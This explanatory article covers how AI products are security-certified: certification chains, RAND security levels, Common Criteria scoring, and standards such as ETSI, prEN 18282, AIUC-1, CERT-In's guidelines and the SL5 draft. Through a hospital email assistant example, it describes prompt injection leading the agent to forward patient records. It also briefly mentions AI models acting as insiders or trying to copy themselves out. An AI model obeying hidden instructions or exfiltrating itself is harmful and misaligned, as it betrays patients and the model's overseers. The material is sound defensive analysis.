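# Security certification of AI products by expert review

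## What it means to certify the security of an AI product

Security certification of an AI product is a formal statement that the product met stated security requirements when independent experts examined it. A certification body, an organisation with no stake in the product, checks the experts' work and issues the statement. The product may be a model, an application or agent that runs on a model, or either of these together with the developer's practices and infrastructure, where the product's security depends on them. Other industries have long used certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US government's standards agency, mentions its use for radio transmitters and amusement rides. Certification of AI products is new, and several of the institutions it needs are still proposals.

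The case for certification by expert review starts with unequal access to information. An AI developer can read the training records, run the model with its safeguards off and check who has had access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A buyer gets an interface and some documentation, and regulators often have little more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more would not close this gap. Many of the details that matter are confidential for good reason, since attackers could use some of them, and outsiders need expertise to understand the rest. Nor are they persuaded by companies' checks on themselves, given how such checks have worked in other industries. They propose that an independent expert examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that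 others can use. Some of them work for organisations that test or certify products, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in this proposal. Their point about access does not depend on that interest, because using a chatbot does not show how well the company guards its weights.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation are different activities, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a hospital's incoming email and drafts replies, and claims that no outsider can get patient records out of it by sending it a message. The obvious attack is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. In an evaluation, a laboratory writes several hundred such messages, sends them to the assistant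 and counts how often records leak. In an audit, an outside firm takes the laboratory's results, interviews the engineers, reads the access logs and judges whether the company's practices match its claims. In certification, a certification body reviews the evidence, decides that it suffices and issues a statement that version 4.2 of the assistant, with named settings, met a published requirement. Accreditation happens before this, when a national body examines the laboratory and the certification body and recognises both as competent.

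An audit may end in a certificate, but an evaluation alone does not certify a product. Carnahan and Phelps explain that testing produces information about whether a product meets a requirement, but not a formal statement that it does.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for the field, defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Certification is attestation by a third party. Accreditation is also third-party attestation, but it applies only to bodies that assess others and covers their competence, impartiality and consistency.

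Under this definition, a certification body can certify only that a product met the specified requirements, not that it is secure in every respect, and the list of requirements may be short. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If buyers want to know that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not help them. Similarly, an AI product could earn a certificate for its login system and encryption even if nobody had tested how the model responds to hidden instructions.

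ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, and that the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. The public tends to expect more. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job auditors have. AI developers also keep changing their products, so a finding that was accurate on the day of the examination can mislead within days or weeks. The certificate in the hospital example therefore names a version and its settings, together known as the evaluated configuration.

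### Who does the examining

The developer, a customer, or someone who is neither can examine the product. ISO/IEC calls these first-party, second-party and third-party assessment.

When the developer of the hospital's assistant runs its own tests and announces that the product meets the standard, it is making a declaration. Declarations are cheap, quick and made by the people who know the product best. Carnahan and Phelps write that they are generally suitable when a failure would do little damage, when penalties for selling a faulty product are adequate, or when somebody can take faulty products off the market. Some AI products fit that description, but a developer's protection of its model weights fits it badly because a stolen copy can't be recalled.

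The hospital's own security staff could test the assistant before the hospital buys it, which would be second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups, government purchasing offices and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because they represent users. Customers have good reason to look for faults, but they usually lack access to the developer's systems and often lack the expertise.

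A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. If a company brings in an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party. A test by an outside firm is therefore not necessarily a third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. If that influence goes far enough, an assessment labelled third-party becomes closer to self-assessment.

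### The chain of roles

A certificate is the final product of a chain of organisations, each with one job. The EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme for hardware and software, is an example of the whole chain. It covers information technology in general and was not designed around AI.

Certification starts with a standard. A scheme owner then writes the rules for applying it: which products qualify, who may examine them, and how long a certificate lasts. The EUCC, an EU scheme, uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted a first version of the scheme in 2020, and the EU adopted the final one in 2024 (ENISA, *EUCC*).

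The vendor writes a "security target", which states what its product protects and which requirements the reviewers will hold it to. For some categories of product, the vendor must base the target on a ready-made set of requirements called a "protection profile". For others, it may define the target itself. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read the target, as the coffee pot illustrates.

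An independent laboratory then studies the documents and tests the product. A certification body, not the laboratory, issues the certificate based on the laboratory's evaluation, so that the testers are not the only ones to judge whether the testing was good enough. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025.

A national accreditation body assesses certification bodies against the standard ISO/IEC 17065 and testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 (ENISA, 2024). The EUCC offers two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which reflect how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. For "high", the national cybersecurity certification authority must also authorise both the laboratory and the certification body. The laboratory must show, for instance, that it can judge how well a product resists state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant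 skills and resources.

Those who rely on the certificate are at the far end of the chain. They may be buyers, but a regulator can also use the chain to get expertise it does not have on staff. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories to check products for workplaces, adds its own policies to the international standards and audits the laboratories afterwards.

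This chain is incomplete for the most capable AI systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create a programme to accredit auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the state of the art.

### Four things a body can certify

ISO/IEC allow almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including a product, an installation, an organisation or a claim. In AI security, four objects matter most, and a certificate for one supports only limited conclusions about the others.

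| Object | What reviewers examine | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The trained model and its behaviour under attack | What an attacker can do once someone connects the model to email, files or payments |
| A product built on a model | One version of an application or agent, with its settings, permissions and filters | How well the model's developer guards the weights |
| A company's management system | Policies and procedures, and whether staff follow them | Whether any particular product resists attack |
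| A facility | The building, hardware and networks that hold the weights | How the model treats a hostile message from an ordinary user |

Management-system certificates cause the most misunderstanding. A company can hold a certificate under ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, without any reviewer having attacked its AI product. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics, auditors and AI companies, warns that people often mistake these certificates for product certificates. The group wants joint certification, which would review both the specific product and the organisation behind it, because an AI product contains so many unknowns that how a company handles risk becomes part of the evidence.

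Brundage and colleagues similarly warn of "abstraction error", which means examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. A model may do well in isolation while the company that runs it keeps the weights on a poorly protected server, where they could be stolen even if the company has never released the model. If the hospital's assistant runs on another company's model, they consider an audit of the assistant's maker fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

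### Security and safety

Security concerns intended harm, while safety also covers unintended harm. If the hospital's assistant invents a drug dose, that is a safety failure, but if an outsider tricks it into sending out patient records, that is a security failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks.

The line is less settled than it looks. Brundage and colleagues define security by what needs protecting: the AI system itself, its infrastructure, the developer's intellectual property and users' data. They include the hijacking of a system to cause harm. But they file misuse, such as a user getting a model's help with a cyberattack, under safety, although the harm is plainly deliberate. Neither usage is wrong. A certification scheme simply has to decide such cases in writing, and the place to do it is the security claim, a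 checkable statement of what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. (How strong an attacker the product should withstand is its security level.)

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software on a user's behalf, bring the two together. The attack that worries people most is "agent hijacking", which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as an attacker planting malicious instructions in data that an agent may read, causing it to take harmful actions. This is an ordinary security problem with an attacker. But when NIST (2026) asked the public for information on securing agents, it also asked about models that undermine security without any hostile input, for example by following the literal wording of a task in a way its author never wanted.

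If the hospital's assistant could send email by itself, it might forward patient records to a stranger because it followed a hidden instruction, or because forwarding them was the shortest way to finish a task. The harm to patients is the same in both cases. A reviewer who only plays the attacker could miss the second kind of failure, so a certificate for an agent needs to state whether it covers harm the agent causes without an attack.

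### Policy that relies on trust

The alternative to certification, common in AI policy, is trust-based policy, in which regulators rely on developers' own commitments, assessments and disclosures without independent checking. A law can be trust-based too, if it requires a company to publish a safety plan but the government takes the company's word that it follows the plan. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, records disagreement over this approach. Three advocacy groups wanted companies to prove their products harmless "rather than relying on the good will of companies", while other commenters feared that compulsory certification or licensing before release would protect large incumbents from new competitors. Certification still requires some trust, because the chain of checks has to end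 somewhere. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that applies to them, though fellow bodies may assess them as well. Reviewers also accept some of what a developer tells them without verifying it. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to assume. Only at the highest level, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026, could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

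## How a security level is defined

A buyer learns little from hearing that an AI product is "level 4", because at least three scales have a level 4 and each measures something different. On the scale from RAND, a US research organisation, it means a system can probably withstand most routine operations by a leading intelligence agency. In the Common Criteria, it means a laboratory examined the product, including its source code, to a certain depth. In India's new audit guidelines, it means using the system carries critical risk, which is a reason to examine the system rather than evidence that it is secure.

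RAND bases its security levels on the attacker a product should withstand, the Common Criteria base theirs mainly on how thoroughly the product is examined, and India bases its levels on how the product will be used. A seller can quote whichever level makes the product look best. A buyer who confuses the scales may pay for a thoroughly documented product that a moderately skilled attacker can break.

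### Grading the attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels for protecting model weights against theft. It defined each level by the attacker a system should stop, and described attackers by their numbers, time and money. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come to this:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
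|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state |
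| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions give weaker assurance at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password cracking to armed break-ins, and the experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to block. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states, so SL4 and SL5 are less certain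 than the levels below them.

At SL2, the developer keeps weights on servers and off staff laptops. The threat model at that level leaves out insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to such a system. The SL3 threat model includes them. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and an elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. RAND calls its lists of security measures benchmarks and "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A certification body would have to turn them into testable requirements before it could certify anyone at SL3.

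A security level also means little unless it specifies what it protects. RAND's 2024 levels concern the theft of weights, and its list of attacks includes prompt injection only when the injected text gets a system to run code. A model whose weights are protected at SL4 could therefore still be manipulated by instructions in a malicious email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. They note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

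There is little public evidence about which security levels frontier developers have reached. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants US developers to be able to reach SL5, but she presented this as her own estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write more cautiously that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Neither statement reports the result of an independent examination, and Thiergart's is well over a year old. A developer's announcement that it has reached SL3 is a first-party declaration until an outsider checks the controls.

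Thiergart also argues that developers should treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider. RAND's attacker classes describe people with budgets, so a scheme that borrowed them would need to add AI insiders.

### Grading the examination

An assurance level indicates how closely evaluators examined a product. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each includes a grade of vulnerability analysis, from VAN.1 to VAN.5, which sets the strongest attacker the laboratory must consider.

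| Level | Name | Added to the evidence | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification, possible without the developer's help | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's own tests and an outline of the design | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Security of the place where developers work | Basic |
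| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Parts of the design in mathematical notation | High |

A laboratory that reads the source code can find flaws that it would miss from outside, so a higher EAL gives a buyer more reason to believe the vendor's claim. It does not extend what the claim covers. If the security target of the hospital's assistant covers only login and encryption, an EAL6 evaluation adds a mathematical model of the login rules but still does not test the assistant against hostile email. The hospital would learn more about the attack it fears from an EAL2 evaluation of a rival product whose target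 did cover hostile email.

Another reason for caution, shown in the last column of the table, is that moving from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, adds work without requiring the product to resist a stronger attacker. Vendors may also replace one component of a level with a tougher one, which the standard calls augmentation. A product at EAL4 with VAN.5 swapped in has to resist a High attacker, while a plain EAL5 product has to resist only a Moderate one.

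A certified product can also have known weaknesses. Under the evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), a laboratory may leave a vulnerability in place as "residual" if exploiting it would take a stronger attacker than the certificate assumes. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, confirms that evaluators need not test whether an attacker stronger than assumed could exploit a potential vulnerability. The analysis does not cover flaws in an encryption algorithm itself.

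The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 replaces the seven grades with three levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". "Basic" requires at least a review of the technical documentation, which manufacturers may be allowed to do themselves. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) lists such self-assessment among the uses of a European method that plans the evaluator's workload in advance. "Substantial" adds a check for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests of the security functions, and is aimed at attackers with limited skill and resources. "High" adds penetration testing against state-of-the-art attacks.

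The EU calls these assurance levels, but they reflect the assumed capability of the attacker as well as the depth of the examination. The EUCC ties "substantial" to VAN.1 and VAN.2, and "high" to VAN.3, VAN.4 and VAN.5. One "high" certificate may therefore assume an Enhanced-Basic attacker and another a High one, so a buyer has to check the VAN level. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels also grade the depth of an audit.

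### Scoring an attack

"Basic" and "Moderate" sound like matters of taste, so the Common Criteria methodology has evaluators work out how much effort an attack takes. They grade five factors:

- the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out, in bands from less than a day to more than six months
- the attacker's general expertise, from layman to several experts in different fields
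- knowledge of the particular product, from public information to secrets that only a few individuals hold
- the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up
- equipment, from what anyone can download to tools that someone has to build specially

Each grade carries points, and the total gives the strength of attacker required. Suppose the hospital's assistant can now send email by itself. An attacker who knows how such agents behave opens a trial account, spends three days trying out wordings, and then sends the hospital one message with a hidden instruction to forward patient records. Version 3.1 of the methodology, the edition of 2017, would score the attack like this:

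| Factor | What this attack takes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three days | 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, through the trial account | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |

The total is 4. Any attack that scores below 10 is within a Basic attacker's reach, so if the security target covered hostile email, the product should fail even at EAL1. If the vendor improved its filters, the attack might instead take an expert (6 points) two months (7) and require information that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3). The total would rise to 16, in the 14 to 19 band that requires a Moderate attacker. If the laboratory found no easier attack, the product would count as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, which is enough for the vulnerability analysis at EAL4. Attacks that score 20 to 24 require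 a High attacker, and those that score 25 or more are beyond a High attacker's reach.

This method suits products that an attacker has to break one at a time. To break into a second smart card, a thief may need another card and another laboratory session. The methodology assumes that evaluators produce a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product, but the score still includes the effort of writing it. For the assistant, the script is a paragraph of text. Once the expert has spent two months writing it, anybody can paste it into an email to every hospital that uses the same version. The 16 points measure only the first attacker's effort, but the hospital also has to worry about all the later attackers, who need no skill and hardly any time. RAND makes a similar point about state agencies, which develop an attack capability once and reuse it at a much lower marginal cost.

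Opportunity is also a poor fit for AI products. The methodology awards points when an attack needs long access or destroys samples of the product, because both make the attack harder to carry out unnoticed. Failed prompts do not destroy a chatbot, and a public service gives anyone access for months. A developer could earn some of these points by spotting and banning accounts that probe for weaknesses, provided the attacker cannot open new ones.

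The scores for time and expertise also go out of date. The methodology accepts that software can substitute for either. An evaluator would probably grade a public AI model that helps write attacks as standard equipment, which adds no points, because it is easy to obtain. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel. As such tools improve, an attack that took an expert two months may take a beginner an afternoon, which would lower the product's score even though the product has not changed.

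Another difficulty is that an attack may succeed only some of the time. A hidden instruction may work on one attempt in fifty. That low success rate would greatly hinder an attacker if each attempt used up a smart card, but it matters little when each attempt requires only an email.

The method can still be useful for AI. The Common Criteria methodology warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of technology. A scheme for AI agents could score the effort of repeating an attack separately from the effort of finding it, and set a date after which the laboratory has to score again.

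### Grading the use

On 4 November 2026, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, published audit guidelines that sort AI systems by the risk of their use. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), an organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, including the seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the scale of impact, exposure, reversibility and how well anyone can assess the system. The combined score puts the system in a low, moderate, high or critical tier.

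The initial score reflects inherent risk, so an organisation cannot move a system to a lower tier just by pointing to its filters and access controls. Nor can it give a low score merely because information is missing. Some features put a system in a higher tier whatever its score, including privileged access to production environments (the live systems an organisation runs on) and the lack of a reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state. An assistant that only drafts email replies would probably have neither feature, but one that sends them might have the second on a strict reading, because nobody can roll back an email that has reached a stranger.

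A system's risk tier determines how much scrutiny it receives. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that low-risk systems need only a self-assessment or basic internal review, while moderate-risk systems need a yearly independent audit by a CERT-In-approved firm. High-risk and critical systems also need independent audits, and this requirement is not relaxed for small firms. For critical systems, CERT-In adds continuous monitoring and a yearly red-team exercise, in which experts act as attackers. The approved auditors examine systems across nine domains, including security.

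A tier describes a system's risk before anyone has audited it. A critical system that has passed its red-team exercise may be far harder to attack than an untested low-risk one. A vendor that advertises "Tier 4" as a mark of quality is misreading the scale, because a higher tier indicates greater risk.

The weak point is that organisations rate their own systems first. Auditors must check the rating, and theirs prevails if it is higher, but The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* points out that an outside auditor may never see a system its owner rates as low. Owners also have a reason to choose a low rating, since it avoids the cost of an independent audit. The article recommends that CERT-In publish examples for each sector and check a sample of low ratings. The examples would at least give outsiders something to compare a doubtful rating with. For now, owners are under only modest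 pressure to rate honestly, because the guidelines legally bind only the approved auditors and not the companies that build AI, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*.

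## The criteria an AI product is assessed against

A reviewer uses criteria to decide what to examine, and a level to decide how strong an attacker to assume or how closely to look. Ideally, criteria are specific enough that two reviewers with the same evidence would reach the same answer, but many published criteria are not.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by ETSI, one of Europe's official standards organisations, is a useful starting point because it covers AI products in general. Its 13 principles and 72 provisions span a product's life from design to disposal. The table lists one provision for each thing that needs protecting. Its examples of evidence and failures are illustrative, and most are based on the hospital's email assistant.

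| What needs protecting | Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer documents where public training data came from and how the model uses it | A record of each source with its address and collection date, which the reviewer spot-checks | Someone reports a poisoned web page, and the developer cannot tell whether the model trained on it |
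| Model weights | The developer puts "proportionate protections" around confidential weights | Access lists, copying records and the results of an outside team's attempt to steal the weights | A former contractor's account can still download them |
| The model's instructions | The developer logs changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model | A change log whose last entry matches the prompt in the live product | An engineer deletes the line against forwarding patient records, and nobody notices |
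| An agent's tools and permissions | The agent has only the permissions it needs, and someone has assessed their risks | A list of permissions set beside a list of functions, and a test of actions outside them | An assistant that should only draft replies can also send them |
| User data | Users learn where and how the product uses, stores and gives access to their data | Storage settings and contracts that match the notice to users | The notice omits that the developer's staff read samples of the email |
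| Suppliers' components | The company repeats the evaluation of any released model it plans to use | Its own results for the exact version in the product | It relies on the supplier's scores for an older version |
| Logs | The operator records system and user actions | Entries from which the reviewer can reconstruct a test attack | The log shows that an email went out, but not which message prompted it |
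| Incident response | The company has incident and recovery plans and tests them | A report of a recent drill, with timings | The only contact in the plan has left the company |

About a third of the provisions are recommendations, which ETSI marks with "should" instead of "shall". They include keeping a log of changes to the system prompt and using independent security testers. A vendor could therefore meet every mandatory provision without an outsider testing its product's security.

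### What the existing instruments certify

A vendor might cite several instruments besides ETSI's standard. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as remote biometric identification, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are writing prEN 18282, a standard that fills in the detail. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies products and companies, launched three AI schemes in October 2026, and CERT-In's audit guidelines followed in November.

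| Instrument | What reviewers examine | What a successful applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | An AI model or system | No dedicated certificate as of January 2026 |
| Article 15 and the draft prEN 18282 | A high-risk AI system | Evidence towards compliance with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certificate for the organisation |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | A certificate, with new tests every quarter |
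| BSI: biometric systems | A product's documentation and its provider's quality management | For now, preparation for the legal assessment |
| BSI: language-model applications | The performance of a finished application | An independent evaluation |
| BSI: AI risk management | How a company handles one product's risks | A certificate and a technical report |
| CERT-In guidelines | An AI system, as closely as its risk tier requires | An auditor's opinion |

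ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any that conflicted with it. The companion document on assessing conformity was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A vendor's claim to meet the standard may therefore be only its own declaration. Estonia's national catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for ETSI's standard, so it does not substitute for the standard under Article 15.

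The draft for Article 15, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is organised by attack. It covers:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data
- model poisoning, which does the same through ready-made components used in training
- model evasion, in which an input causes the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, system prompts or the model itself through its outputs
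- the exploitation of flaws in the model.

For each of these, the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the attack, and to limit the damage. The section on threats specific to generative AI is about a page long, which looks thin for a product like the hospital's assistant. The draft does define prompt injection, including the indirect kind that arrives in a document or email.

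The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity. Other standards cover attacks such as copying the weights from a badly protected server or guessing an administrator's password, so a product could meet prEN 18282 and still have a weak login system. A separate draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN. Standards for the AI Act can skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well. In that case, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Buyers may therefore find problems in the first edition that commenters have already pointed out. There is some time to fix them because the EU has postponed the requirements for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

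AIUC-1 comes closest to what the hospital wants to know, because certification includes testing the agent with attacks. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard, lists six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. LatticeFlow, a vendor that maps its own tests to the standard, counts nine security controls, including adversarial testing by qualified third parties. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, other requirements limit an agent to the data needed for its task and its user's role, and prevent one customer's data from appearing in answers to another.

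Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says there are more than 5,000 attack scenarios and that some requirements are optional. A buyer should ask which optional requirements the vendor met, and how many scenarios an agent can fail and still pass. These descriptions all come from companies that sell related services. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence, and this arrangement creates conflicts of interest.

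Another certificate, from the US organisation HITRUST, covers deployed AI systems. It has up to 44 AI-specific requirements aimed at 13 threats. A company can get it only together with one of HITRUST's general security assessments, and the choice of assessment determines whether it lasts one or two years. This pairing is sensible because an attacker will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether or not it is specific to AI.

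BSI's assurance scheme for language-model applications can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. None of these criteria covers resistance to deliberate attack, although BSI's schemes are easy to mistake for security certificates. The hospital's assistant could earn an excellent report and still send patient records to anyone who hid the right instruction in an email.

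The BSI risk-management scheme leads to a certificate that refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894. The certificate concerns how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, including but not limited to security risks. The biometric scheme is a pilot. BSI can't issue the formal certificate under the AI Act until a government designates it as a "notified body". Biometric Update points out that its competitor DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

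CERT-In's audit criteria cover nine domains, and some are unusually concrete. Hindustan Times reports that an organisation with AI systems in production must keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software behind each system. It must also report certain incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Agents undergo extra checks for prompt injection and tool misuse. If auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the organisation needs a new audit within three months.

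The Indian audit also covers more than security. For example, organisations that use generative AI must have a policy against non-consensual deepfakes of real people and must label AI-generated media. CERT-In released the guidelines without stating when they apply or what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

### Why a management-system certificate is weak evidence about a product

Accredited bodies already issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, based mostly on evidence of how people in the company work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, which is separate from the ISO standard, shows what auditors of company practice look for: version-controlled policies, sign-off by a senior executive, training records and the date of the last review.

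Suppose the maker of the hospital's assistant has all of these. Its engineers test the assistant and find that one in twenty hidden instructions makes it leak patient records. They enter this in the risk register, estimate that a fix would delay the release by four months, and ask the responsible director for a decision. She accepts the risk until the next version, so the hospital would be buying a product with this flaw. An auditor of the management system would still find that it had worked as intended, because the company had identified the risk, measured it, assigned it to an owner and reviewed it on schedule.

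Management systems largely let the company decide how much risk to accept, so it may, without cheating, weigh its own costs more heavily than its customers' losses. ETSI's product standard has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it directs operators to consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls.

As with ISO 27001, no reviewer needs to have attacked the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, but looking for these records does not amount to requiring a particular test result.

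Those who write AI standards and those who sell certification seem to agree that product criteria have to come from outside management system standards. prEN 18282 puts the AI management system in an annex of recommendations. Schellman, which sells both ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and AIUC-1 audits, says AIUC-1 supplies the technical, agent-specific controls that frameworks like ISO/IEC 42001 lack. Schellman profits when clients buy both, but the risk register example suggests it is right.

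A management-system certificate is still useful to the hospital, because a company with a working incident process will probably fix a leak sooner once a researcher reports it. But the hospital shouldn't take the certificate as assurance that there are no leaks.

### The SL5 Standard for facilities that hold model weights

ETSI covers the protection of confidential weights in one sentence about "proportionate protections", supported by general rules on access and infrastructure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, contains the most demanding published criteria. It has 43 controls in ten groups, plus rules for buildings, and is meant for the top of RAND's scale. Each control adds to an entry in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new.

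The draft starts with the requirements that take longest to meet, because the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Rebuilding a data centre or redesigning a chip takes much longer than changing a password policy, which a developer can do in a week.

The building rules adapt US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Model weights must stay inside zones with continuous walls, floors and ceilings. These zones cannot contain wireless devices, and can have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Racks that process the most sensitive models need metal shielding because a state could reconstruct information from the equipment's electromagnetic emissions.

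The weights sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks within a larger network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave it per second. This limit is the last defence against theft. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief with complete control of the connection would need nearly eight months to copy them all. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take just over two days.

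The same limit applies to the model's legitimate output. A hundred kilobytes per second is roughly 17,000 English words per second, which may be plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must be sent out. They suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out. Their main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, which would need to send out less than a company serving the public.

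Chips are another early priority. An AI chip in an enclave must run only signed code and prevent the host computer from reading its memory. Manufacturers must build these features into the design, so developers need to request them years ahead. In March 2026, the task force judged that commercial chips did not yet meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on the computer's main processor for part of this protection.

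The draft leaves several large questions open:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, or does it need the government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect hostile material in the outside data a developer brings in? The draft requires screening but calls the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
- Can long-distance connections between sites be made safe? If not, staff may have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.
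- How low should the limit on outgoing data be?

It also has no measures specific to AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage research, although the task force considers such models a threat. Many ordinary controls are planned for later versions.

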